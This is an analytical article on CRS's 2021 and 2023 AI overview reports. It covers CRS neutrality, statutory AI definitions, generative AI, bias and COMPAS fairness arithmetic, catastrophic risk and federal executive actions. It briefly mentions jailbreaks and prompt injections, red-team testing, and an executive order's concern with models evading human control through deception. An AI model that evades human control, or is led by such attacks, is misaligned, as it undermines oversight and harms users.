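# The Congressional Research Service's overview reports on artificial intelligence, 2021 and 2023

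## What the two reports are and what CRS reports are for

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the research staff of the United States Congress and a department of the Library of Congress. It works for members of both parties and does not recommend policies. Laurie A. Harris, a CRS analyst in science and technology policy, has written two general reports on artificial intelligence (AI) for members and their staff. The first, *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* (R46795), is dated 19 May 2021. The second, *Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 118th Congress* (R47644), is dated 4 August 2023. The 118th Congress sat in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, between the two reports.

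### Whom CRS serves

Congress created a reference unit inside the Library of Congress in 1914, after Senator Robert La Follette and Representative John M. Nelson, both of Wisconsin, pressed for one. For more than fifty years the unit mostly supplied facts and passed on other people's research. In 1970 Congress renamed it the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and told it to do more analysis of its own. Brudnick (2011), in the CRS report *The Congressional Research Service and the American Legislative Process*, explained that a legislature would want such a staff because it would be independent only in theory if the executive branch, which then had more than 2.75 million employees, controlled what it knew. CRS had about 675 employees in 2011, including lawyers, economists, librarians and scientists. Any member of Congress may send them a request, regardless of party or seniority.

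CRS is governed by section 166 of Title 2 of the U.S. Code, which requires it to work "without partisan bias" and requires the Librarian of Congress to allow it "complete research independence". When a committee asks, CRS must help it appraise a legislative proposal, estimate the probable results and compare alternatives. CRS may also prepare studies and reports on its own initiative, in anticipation of requests. Harris's two reports fit best under that clause because they are general overviews.

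For most of the agency's history, the public saw a CRS report only when someone in Congress chose to pass it on. The Consolidated Appropriations Act of March 2018 directed the Library of Congress to publish the reports online. The Librarian announced the website that September in the Library's *Trending* (2018) and promised that new reports would appear there as Congress received them. The Library began with the numbered R series, which includes both AI reports. Shorter briefs were to follow, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the public copies would omit the authors' contact details. Memoranda that analysts write for a single member or committee remain confidential. Harris therefore wrote both overviews knowing that lobbyists, journalists and AI companies could read them too.

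### The rule against recommendations

Section 166 does not ban CRS from recommending policy. It requires CRS to help committees with "determining the advisability of enacting such proposals", which is close to giving an opinion. The rule against doing so comes from CRS's account of its own role. Brudnick wrote that "CRS makes no legislative or other policy recommendations to Congress" and that its purpose is "to inform, not to persuade". The Congressional Research Service (2012) added in a statement of its values that every product goes through several layers of review for fairness and reliability.

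The rule noticeably affects the wording of CRS reports. In the summary of the 2021 report, Harris wrote that "some stakeholders have advocated for slowing the pace of AI development" until research and policy could catch up. "Others have countered" that AI will make lives safer and healthier, and that the government should support it broadly. She did not name either camp in the summary or say whose factual claims had better support. In 2023, Harris used the conditional: "A general concern for Congress might be how to approach AI regulatory efforts". The sentence goes on to mention both innovation and harm, without saying how to balance them.

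Reports in this style can still include specific proposals. Harris's earliest overview, the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), has several. If Congress wished to support more research, it could fund prize competitions or share federal datasets with private developers. If it wanted more AI expertise in government, it could let agencies hire directly or pay for students' education in return for federal service. A congressional aide could put any of these in a bill, but Harris introduces each with a phrase such as "Should Congress wish to" and doesn't say whether Congress ought to act.

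Some former analysts think CRS is too cautious. In the *Washington Monthly*, Kosar (2015) explained why he had left the agency the previous October, after eleven years. He dated this caution to 2006, when a colleague, Louis Fisher, told a reporter about weaknesses in the whistle-blower protection law. Someone in Congress complained, and the agency moved Fisher to another part of the Library of Congress. Managers then repeatedly warned analysts not to write anything that anyone might consider partisan. For a time, they told analysts to call the last section of a report "observations" instead of "conclusion". Analysts padded their work with caveats, which one colleague called "weasel words".

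Kosar blamed his frustration only partly on neutrality. The staff had shrunk from 730 to 600 in a decade while requests from members' offices multiplied; he once answered 660 in a year, many of them about constituents' letters. A gridlocked Congress also had little use for serious research. He complained that analysts had stopped saying what their evidence showed, though he was not asking CRS to take sides. But one of his own examples shows that an analyst could still publish a plain finding. In 2012 the CRS economist Tom Hungerford reported that cuts in the top tax rate had little association with saving, investment or productivity growth. Republicans attacked the paper, Democrats used it against them, and the quarrel went on for months.

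Another former analyst, Richard Grimmett, wrote that there is "no fully neutral, totally non-controversial way" to treat the main elements of a contested issue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* quotes this from a declaration he filed in support of a man who was suing the Library and a former CRS director. The official position, set out in a December 2009 letter, was that staff must protect even the appearance of objectivity.

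Brudnick based the case for neutrality on how members of Congress work. They win their own elections, largely choose their own positions, and need a source that "has no interest in affecting the Member's decisions". CRS analysts help a bill's sponsor find arguments for it and must be just as ready to help an opponent. An analyst who had publicly recommended the bill would find it hard to do both. CRS also has a financial reason to stay neutral, since Congress provides all of its funding. According to Kosar, managers in 2006 still remembered that in the 1990s Congress cut the budget of its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, and abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technology.

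These arguments justify not making recommendations, but they are weaker reasons for CRS to stop weighing evidence, which Kosar regretted. When Harris presented the views of those who advocate slowing AI and those who oppose it, she could have said which of their predictions the evidence supported and still left the choice to Congress.

### The two documents side by side

The 2017 overview was the forerunner of both reports. It is a two-page brief in CRS's In Focus series (number IF10608), and the version of 24 October 2017 was its third. Harris covered the technology, private investment, federal activity and a few issues for Congress, mainly research funding, the workforce and coordination among agencies. The 2021 report covers most of the same subjects at about twenty times the length.

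| | 2021 report (R46795) | 2023 report (R47644) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered pages | 43 | 12 |
| Background | Definitions, terms, history, research and funding (pp. 1–16) | Definitions, history, recent advances, benefits and risks (pp. 1–3) |
| Sectors | No separate section | Health care, education, national security (pp. 4–7) |
| Government activity | Executive branch and Congress (pp. 16–27) | Federal laws and bills (pp. 7–10) |
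| Issues for Congress | Workforce, international competition and research spending, standards, ethics and bias (pp. 27–43) | Regulation, then other considerations (pp. 10–12) |
| Subjects left to other CRS products | Transportation, national security, education | Consumer lending, defense and copyright, among others |

Harris says in both introductions that the report does not attempt to address all applications of AI. In 2021 she referred readers elsewhere for education and national security, but in 2023 she gave each its own section because generative AI tools (those that produce new text, images or code) had made both subjects more pressing.

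The shorter 2023 report supplements the 2021 report. On its fourth page, Harris referred readers to the 2021 report for the US workforce, international competition and federal research investment, standards, and ethical AI. These subjects take up nearly all of the 2021 report's last sixteen pages. A congressional aide who wanted the full CRS overview in August 2023 therefore needed both documents, and for those subjects had to rely on pages that Harris had finished about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The gap matters most for jobs. In 2021 Harris gave about two pages to job displacement and shifting skills, and about five to the supply of AI experts. In 2023 she noted that stakeholders had raised concerns about job losses, but did not update the 2021 discussion.

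Harris also wrote a two-page brief on generative AI in June 2023 (IF12426), which she cited in the August report.

### Evidence of use

CRS keeps its dealings with members confidential, so most use of its work leaves no public trace, but committee papers are an exception. The clearest case is *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a memorandum that the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote for a hearing on 13 December 2023. The staff opened their overview by quoting Harris's definition of AI, and credited her by name, title and report number. They relied on the same report for a sentence on the causes of recent progress. They used the 2021 report, evidently finding its definition still adequate, although Harris's newer overview had been out for four months. The staff knew CRS's recent work, since they also cited its 2023 reports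 on data privacy and on that autumn's executive order on AI.

Harris refined that definition over six years. In 2017 she described AI as computer systems that do things people usually think take intelligence, and gave one example, solving complex real-world problems. By 2021 her examples were the ability to learn, solve problems and "achieve goals under uncertain and varying conditions", wording she adapted from a 2016 White House report. In 2023 she added "with varying levels of autonomy".

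The 2021 wording also appears, almost unchanged, in the House Financial Services Committee's *Beyond I, Robot* (2021), which describes a hearing on AI ethics. A committee task force held the hearing on 13 October 2021, five months after Harris's report. In the description, AI "can broadly be thought of as computerized systems" that learn, solve problems and achieve goals under those same uncertain conditions. The next sentence, on the field's "range of methodologies and application areas", is also very close to Harris's summary. The copy in circulation is an anonymous repost without the footnotes, so it is unclear whether the staff credited her. They could have worked from the 2016 White House report instead, but Harris is the more likely source because two consecutive sentences match hers.

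A third case is less certain. On 18 October 2023 two subcommittees of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a hearing on managing AI risk, and their staff prepared a background paper, or charter. The charter, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), defines AI differently from Harris, as computer systems that can perform tasks that "typically require human intelligence, such as decision-making or content creation". But its next sentence resembles what Harris wrote in August, that AI can encompass a range of "technologies, methodologies, and application areas", with three examples: natural language processing, facial recognition and robotics. The charter adds "algorithms" to the range and gives the same three examples in the same order. Later, where Harris has "most notable areas of advancement", the charter has "most noteworthy areas of advancement", also about generative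 AI and ChatGPT. Both texts then describe ChatGPT as "underpinned by a type of AI called a large language model".

The 32 footnotes on the charter's first seven pages do not mention CRS. The staff cited OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for the sentence on generative AI. Common sources might explain one of these matches, but probably not all of them, and borrowing from Harris is the simplest explanation. Copyright law would have allowed this, because CRS reports are works of the US government, which anyone may reproduce.

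In all three papers, the shared passages are definitions and background. None is a policy consideration, CRS's term for the questions and possible actions it sets before Congress. The papers are good evidence that committee staff used Harris's text when they had to explain AI quickly, though they provide no evidence that her lists of choices changed anyone's mind about a bill.

### Present standing

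CRS's guide to its own work on AI no longer lists the two reports. The version of 12 February 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed both under the heading "AI Overview". Harris and a librarian, Rachael Roan, compiled that version and its successor, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 14 April 2026. Neither report appears in the successor or in the updated version of 20 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

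CRS describes the guide as a selection, so a report can be left off it without having been withdrawn. The publication record of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists only the original version and marks it as active, but that entry dates from September 2023, well before the report left the guide, so it doesn't show whether the report is still active. Most likely the compilers thought that newer work had replaced the two reports. The overview section of the guide now includes Harris's 2025 report on regulating AI (R48555). Age alone does not explain the omission, since the November list includes a primer on generative AI and data privacy from May 2023, which is older than the second overview. Harris's generative AI brief of June 2023 is also still listed, with "Questions for Congress" in its title changed to "Considerations for Congress".

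## How the reports described AI, generative AI and their risks

### Defining AI for a statute

The definition that committee staff borrowed from Harris works as background, but a bill needs stricter wording. In 2021 Harris wrote that defining AI "is not merely an academic exercise" for people who draft laws. She suggested they consider whether a definition is broad enough for the law to keep applying as AI develops, and narrow enough to make clear whom the law affects.

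By then Congress had defined AI twice. The first definition is in section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in 2018. Harris wrote that it incorporated four goals from a standard textbook: systems that think like humans (such as neural networks), act like humans (natural language processing), think rationally (logic solvers) or act rationally (software agents in robots).

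Her account is incomplete, because section 238(g) has five definitions, and a system that meets any one of them counts as AI. Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) lists them. One covers any artificial system that works "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learns from data. Another covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning or learning. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* treats the five definitions as a sign that the Defense Department took the concept's breadth seriously.

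The 2018 act also required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by 13 August 2019. According to Aftergood's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* (2019), the Secretary missed the deadline. That November, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) noted that, according to almost all academic studies, the field has no commonly accepted definition, and concluded that the government had no official one either.

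The second definition, from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, describes AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Under this definition, AI systems perceive those environments, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options.

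Harris gave an example that is hard to classify, robotic process automation, which is software that takes over repetitive office tasks. NASA tried it in accounts payable and in human resources, where 86% of transactions were completed without human intervention. Some people call this AI because it does work that people used to do. Others object that it doesn't learn. Harris reported the disagreement but did not apply either statute to it.

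The 2018 wording leaves open whether a program that pays invoices by fixed rules counts as AI. The program neither learns nor copes with unpredictable circumstances, but it might qualify as solving a task that requires human-like cognition, because a clerk uses cognition to match an invoice to an order. The 2020 definition gives a clearer answer. Its first sentence seems to cover the program, which makes decisions for objectives that people have set, but the second probably excludes it, because a program with rules written in advance does not build models from what it perceives. If the agency later added machine learning to read the invoices, the law would probably cover the system.

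The 2020 definition was less successful at staying up to date. It mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions, but not text or images. A chatbot still fits because it works by predicting the next piece of text, but a reader has to know that to see why. Harris's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) (R48555), also from the Congressional Research Service, reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, added "content" to its own definition in March 2024, partly because of generative AI. That report also repeats her 2021 advice on breadth and clarity. The 2023 overview includes the paragraph on office automation but not the advice.

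### From deepfakes to ChatGPT

In the 2021 report, the word "generative" appears only in the term "generative adversarial network" (GAN). A GAN has two competing neural networks: a generator, which makes fake pictures or other outputs, and a discriminator, which estimates whether they are real. Training uses the discriminator's results to adjust the generator, so the fakes become more convincing. Harris called GANs the main technique behind deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of audio or video, and noted that Congress had just passed a law on GAN research. She also described a benign use in lending, where one model checks another for fairness by trying to predict an applicant's protected class, such as race or sex, from the other model's output.

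Harris wrote that GANs can learn from less data than other deep learning methods. This overstates their ability, because when a GAN is trained on few examples, the discriminator tends to memorize them and the generator stops improving.

OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but the 2021 report doesn't mention GPT-3 or use the term "language model". Harris did mention OpenAI, as a nonprofit that had measured the growth in computing power used to train AI. The closest thing to a text generator in the report is Google's "smart compose", a feature that finishes users' sentences. Harris included it as an example of bias, because Google had stopped it from suggesting gendered pronouns.

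She also described a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) scheme that divides AI into three waves: handwritten rules, statistical learning from large datasets, and systems that adapt to new situations and can explain themselves. Large language models do not fit this sequence well because they are built by statistical learning, like the second wave, and handle unfamiliar tasks, like the third, but cannot reliably explain their results.

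By August 2023 generative AI was the main subject of the section on recent advances. Harris described ChatGPT as a chatbot that runs on a large language model trained on huge amounts of data, mostly from public websites. When a user types a prompt, the model produces human-like words or paragraphs. She traced the improvement to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and to OpenAI's GPT models since 2019.

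In a footnote, Harris wrote that a transformer processes "a sequence of whole sentences (rather than analyzing word by word)", which helps it to "remember" earlier information, and that a technique called attention detects how distant parts of the data depend on each other. Her description of attention is sound, but a transformer doesn't work in sentences. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model can process many tokens at once, regardless of where sentences begin and end. For each token, attention calculates how much weight to give the others. A GPT model uses only earlier tokens, and it writes its answer one token at a time. It "remembers" an earlier passage in a conversation because that passage is still part of its input, which is limited to a certain number of tokens.

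Harris had given more background two months earlier in her two-page brief, the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) (IF12426). Before transformers, researchers generated text with recurrent neural networks, which were slow to train and retained context poorly over long passages. She defined parameters as the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and connected the growth in their number from millions to hundreds of billions with "drastically improved capabilities". GPT-3, for instance, had 175 billion parameters and could translate English into French after few or no examples, and it did better than earlier models built for the purpose. Estimates put the cost of training it at more than $4.6 million.

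The brief also covers foundation models, or general-purpose AI, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Many products can share one such model, so a repair to it may improve them all, and a security flaw or bias can spread to them all. The summary of the August report includes a sentence on this.

Harris used the term "capability overhang" in both documents but explained it differently. In June it meant abilities that developers had not anticipated and that were "emerging as the models grow larger". In August it meant hidden abilities that researchers had not yet found or thought to test for, which is the usual meaning. The difference matters for regulation. If a model has hidden abilities, a test before release can miss them, so regulators would need to keep testing afterwards. Testing today's model gives little assurance about a larger successor if abilities appear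 as models grow. By April 2025, in the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Harris had replaced the term with "emergent abilities", which suits the June definition.

That update covers "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps, and models that handle images, audio and video as well as text. It also describes two kinds of attack: jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, and prompt injections, which disguise malicious instructions as ordinary input. It retains the claim about whole sentences.

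The 2023 report has one sentence on false output, in which Harris wrote that large models are prone to "hallucinating" and are routinely biased, since they learn from the internet and reflect the human biases there. This explains the bias but not the false output, which occurs because a language model learns to produce likely text, and a false statement can be just as likely as a true one, particularly on subjects that its training data barely covers. The April 2025 brief has better examples, including a court case in which a judge threw out expert testimony that contained information invented by AI.

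### Judgements of capability

In 2021, Harris classified all existing systems as narrow AI, built for particular tasks such as filtering spam. She defined general AI as systems that show intelligent behavior "across a range of cognitive tasks" and wrote, without citing a source, that most analysts thought such systems were unlikely to arrive for a decade or longer.

By her own definition, the forecast failed within two years. ChatGPT could write essays and code and answer questions on most subjects, and in 2023 she reported that such models could be adapted to "a wide range of downstream tasks". The analysts may have meant something more demanding, such as a machine that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, in which case their decade runs until 2031. The 2023 report makes no such forecast and does not use the terms "narrow AI" or "general AI".

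Harris also cited a 2020 article in *Science* about stalled progress. Researchers had reviewed work in several fields, including methods for making neural networks more efficient and the retrieval programs in search engines, and found no clear evidence that performance had improved between 2010 and 2019. She presented this cautiously, as a finding about some fields, but it was a poor guide to the next few years, when much of the improvement came from training far larger models. Six pages later she gave a more useful figure, OpenAI's estimate that the computing power used to train certain AI systems had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years before. She used this estimate to show that academic researchers might need more funding, and did not discuss what it implied for the systems' capabilities.

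In 2023 Harris quoted Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that yearly improvement on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, "continues to be marginal", although AI was starting to speed up science. A page later she quoted the same publication on capabilities "unimagined a decade ago". She did not explain how both could be true. One likely explanation is that a model close to the top score on an old test has little room to improve on it, however fast its other abilities grow. The next edition of the Index, cited in Harris's April 2025 brief, supports this. It found that language models had passed human performance on traditional English-language benchmarks and that the field needed more comprehensive tests.

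METR, an independent evaluator, measures progress by a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and some abilities were still growing exponentially in the update. Models did worse on work that required judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

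### Bias and the COMPAS dispute

Of the risks it covers, the 2021 report gives the most space to those from narrow systems that fail or discriminate. Harris described facial analysis software that misclassified darker-skinned women one time in three, and a neural network that misread a stop sign more than 80% of the time after researchers put black and white stickers on the sign. Her most detailed example is COMPAS, proprietary software that courts use in sentencing. It gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will commit another crime within two years.

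In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS produced a disproportionate number of false positives among black defendants, meaning people it labeled high risk who did not face a new charge afterwards. The developers replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. Harris explained that the two sides were using different measures of fairness, and cited a paper by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that showed a tool cannot satisfy every such measure when the groups reoffend at different rates.

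Harris left out the mathematics, which is short. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the software misses. In a group of N people, the software correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). Dividing that by PPV gives everyone it flags, and a fraction (1 − PPV) of those are mistakes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of mistakes divided by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend:

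FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, the group with the higher p must have the higher false positive rate. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with invented figures of 0.6 for PPV and 0.4 for FNR:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
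| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, as the developers would want. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group, which was ProPublica's complaint. To equalize the false positive rates by lowering the first group's to 17% while keeping PPV at 0.6, the software would have to miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders, up from 40%.

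The calculation takes p as given, but p is open to dispute. Harris noted that COMPAS relies on inputs such as arrest history, which can reflect heavier policing of some communities. The outcome has the same problem, because the false positives in the dispute were people without a new charge, and charges depend partly on where the police look. Some of the measured difference between groups may therefore come from policing. Harris reported that Chouldechova did not want courts to abandon such tools, which a large body of research had found more accurate than professional judgement. She wanted proof that they were free of the biases that could cause unequal harm in each setting.

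### Catastrophic risk

Harris wrote little in either report about AI causing catastrophic harm. The 2021 summary mentions calls to slow AI development, but the concerns listed alongside them are bias, unexplained decisions, scarce data and a shortage of expertise. The body of the report does not return to those calls. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, appears only in a quotation that plays it down. Harris quoted "one expert", whom a footnote identifies as Melanie Mitchell, writing in the *New York Times* in 2018. Mitchell thought the greatest danger of AI systems was that "we will trust them too much" without knowing their limits. Too much trust is a real danger, but it would be more dangerous with a more capable system, so it is a weak reason to set aside worries about superintelligence.

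The main passage on security risks in the 2023 report is a single quotation in the section on national security. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, said in Senate testimony in March 2023 that AI systems pose "grave security challenges" for which the country is unprepared, including new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. Harris credited him in a footnote but did not explain how a model might help someone design a weapon, and none of her closing questions for Congress mentions weapons.

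Harris's August 2023 report omits two well-known public warnings about AI. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The words "pause", "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the report. Harris had time to include the warnings, since she covered voluntary commitments that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made in July. Space was limited in a twelve-page overview, but one sentence would have been enough. She could have stayed neutral by reporting both the warnings and the objections to them, as she had done in 2021 with the dispute over slowing AI.

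Her June 2023 brief and its 2025 update also do not mention extinction. Their examples of high-risk uses are mental health therapy and forensic sketches. In R48555, two months after that update, Harris wrote that researchers were still working on how to make AI systems reliably "align with human goals and values". She also quoted a Stanford University report's warning that governments might act too late to prevent "existential or unacceptable risk" if they waited for complete information.

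## How the reports presented executive actions

### Funding, coordinating and using AI

In the 2021 report, Harris gave about six pages to what the White House and the federal agencies had done about AI. She began with two executive orders signed by Donald Trump. Executive orders are written instructions from a president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke them.

Executive Order 13859, issued in February 2019, created the American AI Initiative, which Congress later wrote into law in the National AI Initiative Act. Trump told agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority in their budget requests. All agencies had to review their data and models and open more of them to outside researchers, while protecting privacy and security. The order also covered technical standards, worker training and the removal of barriers to using AI. The National Institute of Standards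 and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, responded that August with a plan for federal work on AI standards.

Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, concerns the government's own use of AI. Under its nine principles, agencies' systems should be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. These principles are too general to determine whether a particular system complies. Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies, and gave it until June 2021 to produce a roadmap. A more practical provision required every agency to publish an annual inventory of its AI uses, except classified and sensitive ones.

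At the time nobody had a full list of federal agencies' uses of AI. Harris relied on a February 2020 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure. Its researchers searched public information about 142 agencies and found AI use cases in 64 of them, or 45%. But they counted any case in which an agency "had considered using or had already deployed" AI for a core function, so fewer than 64 may have been using it. They could also have missed uses that agencies had not made public, and they left out small agencies, active military organizations and intelligence services. Of the 157 uses they found, agencies had built 84 themselves. Harris's own examples include the health department, which used AI to find wrong citations and outdated rules in federal regulations, and the Social Security Administration, which used it to help decide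 claims more consistently.

The White House coordinated AI research through three bodies in the National Science and Technology Council. Agency heads sat on the Select Committee on AI and advised the White House. Below them, a subcommittee of officials with budget responsibilities helped choose investment priorities, and a working group of specialists wrote documents such as the national research plan. The first plan, in 2016, had seven priorities, including long-term research, safety, ethics and shared datasets. When officials asked for comments in 2018, industry groups wanted more detail on specific challenges and goals. The 2019 update added an eighth priority, more partnerships between government and business.

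In nearly all of these activities, the government pays for AI research, organizes it or uses the results. Harris mentioned regulation of companies only a few times. The Food and Drug Administration was working out how to regulate medical software that uses AI, the Federal Trade Commission had held a hearing on algorithms, and OMB had sent agencies a memorandum about private AI. This was a fair picture of federal policy in early 2021, since Trump's two orders, as she described them, gave duties only to agencies.

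### One memorandum in both reports

Russell Vought, then the director of OMB, issued memorandum M-21-06 on 17 November 2020. Executive Order 13859 had called for it. He set out ten principles for overseeing AI outside the federal government, including risk assessment, nondiscrimination, disclosure and coordination between agencies. He also wanted agencies to help AI spread by reducing barriers to its use, opening up government data and taking part in work on voluntary standards.

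Each agency had to produce a plan by 17 May 2021. The plan had to cover the laws under which the agency could regulate AI, the information it collected about AI from the companies it regulated, any rules that hindered AI, and any new rules it was considering. A full set of plans would have shown Congress what agencies could do without new legislation.

In a report published two days after the deadline, Harris wrote that the plans "are due on May 17, 2021", presumably because she had written the passage earlier and not updated it. In 2023 she wrote that "few agencies appear to have provided comprehensive, publicly available responses". Readers can't check this finding, because the footnote cites only the memorandum itself, which Vought wrote before any agency could respond, and Harris did not name the agencies that had complied or say how many she had looked at. She also left out the deadline,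 so readers of only the 2023 report would not know that the missing plans were more than two years late. One possible reason for the delay is that Joe Biden had replaced Trump by the time the plans were due, and his administration may have had little interest in enforcing them.

### The company commitments and two omissions

The 2023 report has no section on the executive branch. It cites M-21-06 in a discussion of regulation, as evidence that the government had considered separate rules for each sector. The main new executive action appears a few paragraphs later. On 21 July 2023, two weeks before the report came out, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

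Harris stated clearly that the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and noted that the administration had reportedly consulted 20 other countries. But she barely described what the companies had promised, beyond quoting the phrase "safe, secure, and transparent development", so an aide could not have learned from the report which promises might belong in a bill. The companies had agreed, among other things, to test their systems before release, to protect unreleased model weights (a trained model's parameters) from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

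The 2023 report does not cite Trump's Executive Order 13960 by number. Harris wrote that agencies must keep inventories of their AI uses, but she attributed this requirement to a 2022 law and did not mention that Trump's order had already required inventories in 2020.

Harris also left out the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. This nonbinding statement lists five protections that people should have when automated systems affect them, such as notice that a system is in use and the option of a human alternative. This omission is more serious because the Blueprint deals with bias and unexplained decisions, two of the risks that Harris emphasized. Biden cited the Blueprint in his executive order on AI less than three months after the 2023 overview was published. CRS's report on that order lists the Blueprint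 first among the earlier work behind it, followed by NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the 2023 overview mentions in a footnote.

### What the spending figures count

The 2021 report lists the Defense Department's fiscal year 2020 budget for AI research as $5.0 billion on page 9 but about $4 billion on page 35, even though Harris introduced the second figure with "as previously noted". In 2023 she put the department's unclassified AI investments at about $1.1 billion for fiscal year 2023. The $5.0 billion and $1.1 billion figures count different things, so the difference between them does not mean that the Pentagon cut its AI spending by nearly four-fifths.

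| Defense figure | Fiscal year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.0 billion | 2020 | Enacted budget for AI research and development, as estimated by Bloomberg Government |
| About $4 billion | 2020 | "Funding for AI activities"; no source given |
| $1.4 billion | 2020 | Spending on unclassified contracts related to AI |
| About $1.1 billion | 2023 | The department's unclassified budget request for AI |

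Harris used an outside estimate for 2020 because defense agencies had not reported their AI spending in the government's annual survey of computing research. Bloomberg Government put the request for fiscal year 2021 at the same $5.0 billion. Harris named three parts of it, which total $950 million, less than a fifth of the request: $568 million for the research agency DARPA, $250 million for Project Maven, which brings AI into existing military systems, and $132 million for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. She did not say what the rest was for. The $4 billion figure may remain from a draft that used an earlier estimate, perhaps one made before Congress passed the budget.

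The $1.1 billion is the department's own figure, and Harris warned in a footnote that actual investment might be higher. By the same measure, the department spent just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016. If spending rose steadily, the 2020 amount was between these two figures, and Bloomberg Government's estimate for that year was roughly five to eight times as large. Secrecy is unlikely to explain most of this gap, since Bloomberg's analysts could not see classified budgets either. They probably defined AI more broadly and included programs in which it was only one component.

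The 2021 report also gives a figure of $1.1 billion, but for AI research at civilian agencies in fiscal year 2020. That total combines $660 million for programs devoted to AI with $466 million for AI work inside other computing programs.

These differences affect Harris's comparison with China, whose government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, according to a Georgetown University research center. With $4 billion for defense and $1.1 billion for civilian agencies, the United States appears to be about level with China or ahead. Under the department's narrower measure, the American total would be only about $2 billion, and China might be ahead. Harris cautioned that countries count AI spending differently and that investment data should be "treated as only indicative of trends".

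### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 87 days after the second report. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wrote in *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the administration relied on executive powers because Congress could not agree on legislation. The order built on the companies' voluntary commitments, but some of its provisions were compulsory.

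The text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Under the act, the Secretary of Commerce was to require any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" to report its training plans, its protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. "Dual-use foundation model" meant a general-purpose model that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Harris had not mentioned loss of human control in her August overview.

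Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold for a general model. Researchers estimated at the time that no existing model had passed that threshold, though OpenAI's GPT-4 was just under it, so the rule mainly applied to future models.

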